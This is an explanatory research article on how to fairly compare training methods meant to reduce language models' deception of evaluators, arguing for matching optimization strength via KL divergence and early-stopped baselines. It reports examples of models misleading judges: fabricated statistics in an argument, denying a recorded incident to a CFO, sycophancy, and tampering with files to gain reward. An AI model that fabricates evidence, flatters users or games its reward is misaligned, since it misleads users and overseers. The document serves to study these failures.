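# Matching optimization strength when comparing training methods meant to reduce deception of evaluators

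## Deceived evaluators, proxy rewards and the training methods being compared

Developers tune language models on judgements of quality. A person, or another model standing in for a person, rates some answers above others, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more common. When the judge cannot tell good work from bad, a model may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. Researchers have proposed several changes to training to prevent this, but these proposals are hard to compare fairly because two training runs seldom push a model equally far from where it started.

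*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the underlying problem. Readers were given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals. After training, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations citing named researchers, dated studies, and gains of billions of dollars a year to national economies. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. The reader agreed with the model and cited the statistics as the reason. Before training, the same model had defended the same wrong answer with loose reasoning and no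 figures.

Nobody had asked the model for invented statistics. It was trained on scores from a second model, which had learned from other people's ratings what sort of argument people approve of. Training made arguments of that sort more frequent because they scored higher.

Judges can miss errors because they lack time, but also because nobody ever tells them the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with assistants that argued for assigned answers. Without feedback, participants whose assistant had been consistently wrong still adopted its position 48 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The questions were deliberately hard (a test group choosing between two options got 47 per cent right),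 so these rates probably overstate how often people yield on familiar topics.

### What counts as deceiving an evaluator

A model deceives its evaluator when its output leads the evaluator, whether human or model, to accept something false or rate bad work as good. Experimenters have measured this by counting at least three different things.

Wen and colleagues measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that human evaluators mark as correct. They compute it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in accuracy is not mistaken for a change in persuasiveness.

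A second measure is agreement with a user's false belief, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as sycophancy. The paper measures how often a model endorses something untrue that the user has stated or implied, such as a mistaken calculation. It excludes errors the model would have made without any hint of the user's opinion.

The third is contradiction of known context. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) calls a response deceptive when it is directly contradicted by earlier text in the conversation. In one example, the model's instructions include a log entry recording that the company's app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users on September 1st. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has, followed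 by an accurate report that app usage is up 12 per cent.

Only the first of these measures requires that somebody be fooled. The other two are based on the text alone, so the reader has to infer that a judge would have been fooled. The measures also differ in which cases they count. A fluent wrong answer raises Wen and colleagues' rate even if the model could not have answered correctly, while Cundy and Gleave's definition covers only falsehoods contradicted by information the model had been given. A method that lowers one measure may therefore leave another unchanged.

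None of the three requires intent. To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to assert what one believes to be false to make someone else believe it, and a count of accepted errors cannot establish that. Wen and colleagues distinguish "unintended" from "intended" misleading, but they mean the developers' intent. They call misleading behaviour intended when researchers induce it with special prompts, doctored data or rewards built to be exploited. This distinction matters for detection, because a probe that reads a model's internal activations had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model built to misbehave, yet did little better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way.

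### From judgements to a training signal

A language model under training is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before the optimization under study, and researchers measure change from it. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reference policy is typically a model already trained on sample answers to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train that instruction-following model. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its answers score higher.

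The reward model commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties preferences to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If a confident tone swayed the people who gave those preferences, it will raise a response's score.

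The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximizes. A ground-truth measure is a more reliable test of correctness or honesty that experimenters use only for evaluation; training on it would make it another proxy. Wen and colleagues' programming task has both, along with human judgements. The human evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program to judge whether it was correct. To imitate this, the proxy reward gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The ground-truth measure was whether the program passed all the available tests, 34 on average, so an incorrect program could still receive full reward.

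The evaluator can be a person, an AI judge or an automatic checker such as a unit test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that all three leave a gap between what developers want and what the score records. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. A checker that tests only the final answer cannot tell a sound derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. When a model gains reward through such a gap, by behaviour its designers did not want, researchers call this reward hacking. Evaluator deception is the kind of reward hacking in which the gap comes from the evaluator's false beliefs.

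### How the common algorithms use the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each score with a learned prediction of how well the policy should do, and limits how much the policy can change at each update. Instead of using a learned prediction, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group. Under both algorithms, the policy learns from its own fresh output, so it can produce and learn from answers that nobody put in the data. If one of those answers fools the evaluator, the next update reinforces it.

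Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. The policy generates nothing during training, and there is no separate reward model. Lambert points out that DPO still fits an implicit reward, based on how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference policy. The evaluator's mistakes enter training through the labels on the pairs.

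Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's parameters. With n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, but with n = 1,000 the user sees only answers from the extreme top of the evaluator's ranking, where the evaluator's errors matter most.

### Measuring change from the reference policy

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt it is

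KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the reference policy, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, taken over the answers that the trained policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a cautious correct one and a confident wrong one, and that the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If training brings both to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If training continues until the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence rises to about 1.76 nats. Exchanging the two policies in the formula changes the result (the first case would give 0.37), so the direction has to be fixed, and RLHF generally uses the one given here. The divergence in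 the first case would still be 0.51 nats if the labels were swapped and the correct answer became more likely, because KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, regardless of whether the change was towards honesty.

Many training runs include a KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from π₀, so the objective is the average proxy reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The developer chooses the coefficient β, but the divergence at the end of the run also depends on the reward and on how long training lasts. Lambert uses β this way, as do Cundy and Gleave, but Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimization.

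Optimizing harder against a proxy reward helps at first and may then do harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by treating one large reward model as the ground truth and training smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the true score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak. Using a model as the ground truth made thousands of measurements practical, but the results don't directly measure the effect on human judgments. Deception can also begin before the peak, since an answer may improve in some respects and mislead in others.

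### The methods proposed

The proposals for reducing deception intervene at different points in this pipeline.

- Myopic training with approval shortens the horizon over which a model learns to gain reward. In the version of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, training optimizes each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, and never for what actually follows. This removes the incentive for reward hacks that need several steps; Farquhar and colleagues state that it cannot cure sycophancy within a single reply.
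- Lie detectors can assist the people who label the training data. Cundy and Gleave train a classifier on the model's internal activations, using a small set of examples already known to be truthful or deceptive, and send the responses it flags to a more careful and more expensive labeller.
- A penalty on agreement changes the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues subtract a charge for endorsing the user's stance, and derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level.
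- Debate changes what the judge gets to see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.
- Feedback after outcomes are known changes when the judge decides. The method in *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulation of what would follow from the model's advice before they rate it.

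Each of these methods may reduce deception in the way its designers hope, but it may also change how strongly training optimizes the proxy reward. Suppose an ordinary run raises the proxy reward by two points and produces a model that deceives its judge in 30 cases out of 100, while a run with one of the new methods raises the reward by one point and produces a model that deceives in 20. The lower rate may only reflect the smaller gain in reward. The ordinary run also passed through a one-point gain, and if the experimenters had stopped it there, its model might have deceived the judge in 20 cases as well, or in 15.

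That halted run is an early-stopped baseline, which holds optimization strength equal. Optimization strength is how far a procedure has pushed a model toward high proxy reward. It can't be measured directly, but KL divergence, proxy reward and compute (the amount of calculation used) are imperfect measures of it. A matched comparison evaluates methods at equal values of one of these measures. Plotting the rate of deception against such a measure gives each method a deception curve instead of a single figure. Most published comparisons give only the single figure, which leaves open whether a method that yields less deception than another is better or just optimized less.

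## Why a weaker optimizer can look like a safer method

How often a trained model deceives its evaluator depends on the training method and on how hard the developers optimized with it. Write D(m, s) for the rate of deception that method m produces at optimization strength s. Suppose that experimenters run an ordinary method at strength s₁ and a new method at strength s₂, and then compare the two models. The difference they observe has two parts:

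D(new, s₂) − D(ordinary, s₁) = [D(new, s₂) − D(ordinary, s₂)] + [D(ordinary, s₂) − D(ordinary, s₁)]

The first bracket is the method effect, the change from switching methods at the same strength. The second is the strength effect, the change from running the ordinary method at a different strength. Both brackets contain D(ordinary, s₂), the ordinary method's rate of deception at the new method's strength, which a study with one run of each method doesn't measure. The two observed rates are compatible with any value of it, so they don't show whether the new method helps or harms. Repeating both runs with new random seeds makes the estimate of the observed difference more precise but leaves the gap in strength unchanged.

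Differences in optimization strength matter because bad behaviour can increase with strength. In *SpecBench* (2026), a study of reward hacking by coding agents, the gap between proxy performance and real performance widened as the agents' step budget grew. *SpecBench* attributes this to early steps capturing most of the legitimate gains, while later search increasingly finds solutions that exploit the proxy. A comparison would therefore favour an agent with few steps over one with many, whatever other differences there were between them.

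Giving both methods the same settings does not remove the problem. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares the safety effects of six training objectives while holding the data, domain, model architecture and optimization fixed. This sensibly rules out differences in data, but the same number of training steps can change a model more under one objective than another. Lambert notes that methods use different amounts of KL divergence, with PPO using far more than best-of-n.

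In research on forgetting, one apparent difference between training methods turned out to be largely a difference in how far they moved the model from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models on new tasks, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised training on sample answers. At equal success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a small image classifier and plotted the loss of old skills against KL divergence from the starting model (in the opposite direction to that usual in RLHF). Both methods fell on one curve, which accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. In the language models the fit was looser, at 71 per cent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the classifier least. A classifier given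 supervised training on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser relationship, with a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Deception also differs from forgetting, because almost any large change to a model might disturb unrelated skills, but training makes a model more deceptive only if it moves the model towards misleading answers, which depends on the reward.

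### How the reward determines the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues derive this dependence for an idealized form of training. The objective is the average reward minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀), so a β of 2 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.5, and a larger β means stronger optimization. If the model can represent any distribution over answers and training reaches the optimum, the result is the exponentially tilted policy:

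π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward r(y). It then divides by Z, the average weight under the reference policy, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

In a small example, a prompt has three types of answer, and the reference policy gives an honest but poor answer with probability 0.6, an honest good one with probability 0.3 and a deceptive one with probability 0.1. The evaluator in the ordinary method is fooled by the deceptive answer and scores the three types 0, 1 and 2. At β = 2 the weights are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.6, 2.22 and 5.46, which add up to Z = 8.28. The deceptive share is 5.46 / 8.28, or 66 per cent, and the policy has moved 1.06 nats from the reference policy.

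The first theorem in the paper applies to any behaviour. Let g equal 1 when an answer is deceptive and 0 when it is not, so that the average of g is the rate of deception. Then

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov₀(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The reference policy's own answers determine the covariance, Cov₀, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases deception exactly when the deceptive answers the model was already giving carry more weight, on average, than its other answers.

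For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the rate before training, m₁ is the average weight of the deceptive answers and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example m₁ is 54.6 and m₀ is 3.13, so the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × 51.5 / 8.28, or 0.56. Added to the initial 10 per cent, this gives 66 per cent again.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy deceives half the time and approaches zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected from amplification. That protection holds at moderate optimization strength but weakens as β rises, because m₁ keeps growing. If the deceptive answer in the example starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 10, with the difference going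 to the good answer, its share is 1.5 per cent at β = 2 but 27 per cent at β = 5. Only a starting probability of exactly zero would rule out the increase, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model ordinarily gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability. In practice, though, training may never sample a very rare answer and so never amplify it.

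When optimization is weak, the average of g changes by approximately β · Cov₀(g, r), which uses the reward itself instead of its exponential. The direction of the change then depends on whether deceptive answers have a higher average reward than the others. In the example, the covariance is 0.15, so the approximation predicts 17.5 per cent deception at β = 0.5, where the exact figure is 19.9 per cent. At β = 2, it predicts 40 per cent, which is far too low.

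Shapira and colleagues also show that the exact slope at any strength is the covariance between g and r under the current policy. In the example, deception rises at 15 percentage points per unit of β at the start, 32 at β = 1 and 27 at β = 2. The slope eventually falls towards zero as the policy comes to give almost only the deceptive answer. The same difference in strength between two runs can therefore change the amount of deception a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the runs stop.

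Best-of-n has a formula of its own:

average of g after selection − average of g before = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

Here U(y) is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y, so U^(n−1) is the chance that none of n − 1 further draws scores higher than y. Selection amplifies deception when deceptive answers are common near the top of the ranking. In the example, best-of-n returns a deceptive answer whenever at least one of the n draws is deceptive, which happens 34 per cent of the time with four draws and 65 per cent with ten.

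This formula depends only on how the evaluator ranks the answers. If the evaluator scored the deceptive answer 2.5 instead of 2, best-of-n would return the same mixture of answers, but the tilted policy would give the deceptive answer more often. The same flaw in a reward model can therefore cause harm under one optimizer but not another.

The best-of-n result is exact if no two draws tie for the top score. The tilted policy is a limit that real training only approximates, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that finite preference data, model capacity and compute could change the predicted effects. The theorems show what the direction of the strength effect depends on, but not how large the effect would be in an actual training run.

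### A worse method with a lower rate of deception

Now suppose that developers try a new method whose evaluator is more easily fooled and scores the deceptive answer 2.5. They run it at β = 0.5, perhaps out of caution. The weights are 1, 1.65 and 3.49, the deceptive share is 24 per cent, and the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. Someone who compared the two finished models would conclude that the new method had cut deception from 66 per cent to 24. The comparison comes out the other way at any equal strength:

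| What the comparison holds equal | Ordinary method deceives | New method deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (β = 2 against β = 0.5) | 66.0% | 24.2% |
| β = 0.5 | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| β = 2 | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| KL divergence of 0.11 nats | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| KL divergence of 1.06 nats | 66.0% | 68.2% |

Rerunning the ordinary method at β = 0.5, as at the beginning of this section, splits the observed difference of −41.8 percentage points into a method effect of +4.3 and a strength effect of −46.1. Raising the new method to β = 2 instead gives a method effect of +18.1 and a strength effect of −59.9. Both splits are correct. The method effect has no single size because the extra half point of reward for deception has a larger effect when optimization is stronger, though in this example the method effect is positive throughout.

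The gap is also narrower at equal KL divergence than at equal β. The new method gives the deceptive answer a larger reward, so at the same β it moves further from the reference policy. Matching on divergence compensates by using a lower β for the new method or a higher β for the ordinary one.

A low KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. The new method more than doubled the rate of deception, from 10 per cent to 24, with a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit the starting model already produces, so methods cannot be ranked by vulnerability according to how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

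The numbers in the example are invented, and they establish only that a reversal is possible without extreme rewards. A related pattern occurs in real training, where weaker learning can accompany a lower rate of bad behaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could earn the proxy reward dishonestly by tampering with files in its programming task. Every intervention tested on a 7-billion-parameter model brought such hacking below 20 per cent. But inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training in the hope that the model will not adopt it otherwise, also suppressed legitimate performance early in training, and performance only partly recovered. Legitimate performance held up when the experimenters instead penalised detected tampering or removed every example of hacking from the data for the initial supervised stage. A table of hacking rates alone would hide this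 difference, because every intervention would appear to have worked.

### When more optimization reduces deception

The confound can also make a good method look worse. If the evaluator recognizes deception and scores it low, the covariance between deception and score is negative, and more optimization makes deception rarer. For example, suppose the starting probabilities are the same, but the evaluator checks quotations against the source and scores the honest poor answer 1, the honest good answer 2 and the deceptive answer 0. The ordinary method then produces deceptive answers 5.3 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 0.5 per cent of the time at β = 2.

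Suppose that a new method has an even better evaluator, which scores the deceptive answer −0.5, but that its developers stop at β = 0.5. It deceives in 4.1 per cent of answers, roughly eight times the rate of the ordinary method at β = 2. Comparing only those two runs would lead the developers to abandon the new method, even though it deceives less often than the ordinary one at either strength, with rates of 4.1 per cent against 5.3 at β = 0.5 and 0.2 against 0.5 at β = 2.

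Evaluators of both sorts are common. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user had suggested something false. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Mild optimization should increase sycophancy on those prompts and reduce it on most of the others, and a best-of-n experiment in the paper supports these predictions. The two sets of answers may also have differed in tone, since the model wrote them under different instructions, and the researchers accept that some of the measured preference could be for style.

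The effect of optimization strength on a test set is an average over its prompts. Two benchmarks with different proportions of each kind of prompt could therefore show effects of opposite sign, even with the same models and reward.

The sign can also change within a single method. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare but very high rewards outweigh the ordinary ones once β is large. To illustrate, suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are deceptive and all score 1. Among the honest answers, 95 per cent score 0 and the remaining 5 per cent score 3. The deceptive answers have the higher average reward, so deception at first increases, from 50 per cent to 58 per cent at β = 1. By β = 2, the rare high-scoring answers outweigh the deceptive ones, and deception falls to 26 per cent. If the rare high-scoring answers were deceptive instead, a method could look honest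 at low strength and become deceptive at higher strength, so results at one strength don't reliably predict results at another.

True quality can also change in different ways as optimization gets stronger. Wahi, drawing on earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled answers, lists four patterns: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise treats divergence between proxy and target as a possibility to measure, not an inevitable result of stronger optimization. So it would be a mistake to correct for strength by assuming that the more strongly optimized model was at a disadvantage.

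### The early-stopped baseline

A comparison needs at least the missing quantity D(ordinary, s₂). Experimenters can estimate it by stopping the ordinary method when it reaches the strength of the new one and measuring deception there. This often takes little extra compute, because many training runs save intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints, and only the evaluation has to be repeated. In the three-answer example, an ordinary run stopped at β = 0.5 would have shown 20 per cent deception, so the new method would no longer have appeared to be an improvement.

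Stopping a run early differs from training to completion with a smaller β, but Gao and colleagues give some reason to treat the two alike. When they varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the true score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, and they describe the penalty's effect on that score as akin to early stopping. If developers had presented the penalty as a remedy for overoptimization, they could have shown an improvement over a long run without it, but not over the same run stopped at the right moment. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert instead argues that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence.

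Early stopping can be a strong competitor. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking and uses it to decide when to halt training. Halting an ordinary run this way substantially improved its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and raised it above that of a run with a KL penalty. The stopping point was chosen using the detector, so the result doesn't show that one chosen without it would work as well.

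Researchers who compare the efficiency of algorithms have taken similar precautions for years. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, argues that such comparisons must consider both reward and KL divergence, because a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence is not necessarily an improvement. It reports 22 runs with different settings, evaluating the policy after every 100 training steps. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient for a new algorithm and for PPO, and found that the two achieved very similar rewards at similar divergences. Adding a measure of deception to sweeps like these would provide the early-stopped baseline.

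One may object that developers choose between whole procedures, each with the optimization strength it has in practice, rather than between methods at equal strength. Weak optimization may even be part of how a method works, as with myopic training, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition." On this view, if the finished model deceives less, it hardly matters whether the method itself or its weaker optimization is responsible.

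But stopping the ordinary method early is also a complete procedure, and developers already know how to do it. If a new method is safe only because it optimizes weakly, they can get the same safety this way. In the three-answer example, they would do better than with the new method. At β = 0.5, the ordinary method gives a good honest answer 36 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 34 and 24 per cent for the new method. The finished ordinary model is worse than both, with 27 per cent good answers and 66 per cent deceptive ones, so the new method looks good when compared with it.

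The objection is partly right when developers don't know when to stop training. If deceptive answers fool the evaluator, developers can't tell from the proxy reward or the evaluator's approval that a run has gone on too long. Early stopping can't protect developers who have no ground-truth measure, but a method that kept deception low however long training continued would. To support that claim, experimenters would have to train with the new method well past its usual stopping point and show that deception did not rise. The objection also holds if the new method produces better work than the early-stopped baseline at the same rate of deception. A run stopped near its start deceives about as often as the reference policy but may have learned almost nothing, so the comparison has to include a ground-truth measure of quality as well as the rate of deception.

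If experimenters stop the ordinary run at the checkpoint with the least deception, they favour the ordinary method and may select the untrained model. It is fairer to fix the strength first and measure deception afterwards. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run may also differ from the end of a short one, particularly if the schedule shrinks the updates over time, so a separate short run is a useful check. The result also depends on how strength is measured. In the example, the ordinary run would stop at 20 per cent deception if the experimenters matched the new method's β, but at 23 per cent if they matched its KL divergence.

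## Matching by KL divergence

KL divergence is a natural first choice for matching two runs because researchers can measure it with only the trained model, the reference policy and a set of prompts, without knowing which answers are deceptive. KL(π ‖ π₀) is a sum over every possible answer, and a language model can write infinitely many, so researchers estimate it from samples.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled answers

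The sum weights each answer by its probability under the trained policy π, so the samples have to come from that policy. Experimenters draw answers, compute the probability of each under both models, and average the log ratios. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio of a whole answer is a sum over tokens:

ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = Σₜ [ ln π(yₜ | earlier tokens) − ln π₀(yₜ | earlier tokens) ]

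The average is correct in expectation but noisy. An answer that is more likely under the reference policy than under the trained policy has a negative log ratio, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured the noise on a small model, GPT-2, trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one answer for each of 512 prompts, the plain average was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Ten answers per prompt reduced the standard deviation to 0.05.

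A widely used alternative adds a correction term that keeps the estimate from going negative. In this test it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few answers that were much more likely under the reference policy produced very large values. Amini and colleagues propose replacing the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Their version never goes negative, takes little more computation, and had a standard deviation of 0.11 with one answer per prompt.

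Longer answers tend to accumulate more divergence because each token adds a term to the sum. If two models each differ from the reference policy by 0.02 nats per token, the one that writes 100 tokens is 2 nats away and the one that writes 300 is 6 nats away. Preference training often changes length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that models trained with DPO keep writing longer answers after quality stops improving. In its own experiments, answer length explained more of the variation in the log ratio for a model with 1 billion parameters than for larger ones. Two runs with the same total divergence may therefore have changed in different ways, one of them largely by writing longer answers, so a matched comparison should also report average length.

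Experimenters also average the divergence over prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean a divergence of 1 nat on every prompt, or 10 nats on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. If the evaluator is easy to fool on just that tenth of the prompts, the two cases will differ greatly in deception. Experimenters should at least measure the divergence for both methods on the same prompts, preferably the ones they use to measure deception.

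### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n, researchers generally skip the sampling and use a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the answer returned. With a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. With the best of n draws, the density of u is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that answer. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

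Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which Gao and colleagues treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that u varies smoothly, which is false when a single answer has substantial probability. In their simplest example, the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability and the evaluator prefers one of them. Selection can at most double the probability of the preferred answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is.

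| n | Formula | Exact value with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats | 0.69 nats |

The formula is accurate when n is small compared with the number of answers the model might plausibly give, as with long free-form replies. It fails on prompts with one obvious reply. Beirami and colleagues found it loose for "What is the capital of France?" even at n of about 20. They offer a better estimate that uses the reference policy's probability for the answer returned. Tied scores also make the formula inaccurate. Suppose the proxy reward is a pass or a fail, and half of the reference policy's programs pass. If selection breaks ties at random, the right-hand column of the table applies however varied the programs are.

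Overstating the divergence can distort a comparison of deception. In the three-answer example with the easily fooled evaluator, best-of-ten returns the deceptive answer 65 per cent of the time. The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 nats, but the true value is 1.24. The tilted policy for the same rewards deceives 72 per cent of the time at 1.24 nats and 77 per cent at 1.40, so relying on the formula would widen the apparent advantage of best-of-ten from 7 percentage points to 12. Beirami and colleagues call published curves of reward against divergence conservative for best-of-n, because its true trade-off is at least as good as the one plotted. But when deception rises with optimization strength, overstating the divergence makes best-of-n look better than it should in a comparison of deception.

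### Matching two runs

To match two training runs, experimenters save checkpoints throughout both, estimate each checkpoint's divergence from the same reference policy, and measure deception at each. The checkpoints rarely fall at the same divergence, so the experimenters interpolate. Suppose an ordinary run has checkpoints at 2, 5 and 9 nats, with deception rates of 15, 24 and 40 per cent, and a new method finishes at 6 nats with a rate of 22 per cent. A straight line between the ordinary run's last two checkpoints gives 28 per cent at 6 nats. The new method's advantage is therefore 6 points at matched divergence, compared with 18 points between the two final models.

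The ordinary run's deception rises by 4 points per nat in that range, so an error of 0.16 nats in the divergence estimate would shift the result by only about 0.6 points. An error of 2.5 nats, typical of the unstable estimator in the film-review test, would shift it by 10 points and could reverse the conclusion. Interpolation also works only where the two runs' KL ranges overlap. If the new method never goes beyond 6 nats, the comparison can't show how it would behave at 9.

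Giving both runs the same KL penalty coefficient does not ensure that they reach the same KL divergence. The optimal policy depends on the reward and the coefficient only through their ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on more consistent preference labels produces larger differences in score. A method that improves the labels could therefore push the policy further from the reference under the same penalty coefficient.

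Rafailov and colleagues show that the same coefficient can produce very different divergences. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven coefficients and three objectives, DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. With the same coefficient, the smallest model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger ones. IPO generally reached lower divergences than DPO and also seemed less prone to overoptimization, so some of its apparent robustness at equal coefficients may come from its models staying closer to the reference policy.

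Even identical settings can give different divergences. Amini and colleagues repeated a reinforcement learning run five times, using the plain sampling estimate in the penalty, and both the reward and the divergence varied considerably between repetitions. Experimenters therefore need to measure the divergence of every run, including repeats with new random seeds.

### Quality as a function of divergence

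Gao and colleagues did much to establish the practice of plotting a true score against KL divergence. Their ground-truth reward model, which they call the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept a tenth of these for validation. They optimized against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n.

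Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves described the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the algorithm and the proxy. Roughly, a determines the early gains and b determines the later losses. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gains would be gone by 25 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so overoptimization did less damage.

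Gao and colleagues found these curves by trying several and keeping the ones that fit. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite.

These curves describe quality in a setting where nothing fools the ground truth. The gold model labelled the training pairs, so every error in a proxy came from learning those labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the overoptimization that arises when human labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want. This is evaluator deception, and its curve could have a different shape.

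In the same experiments, the divergence during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadrupled its divergence, whereas doubling n in best-of-n adds at most about 0.7 nats. Reinforcement learning reached its gains, and began to lose them, at a far higher divergence than best-of-n did.

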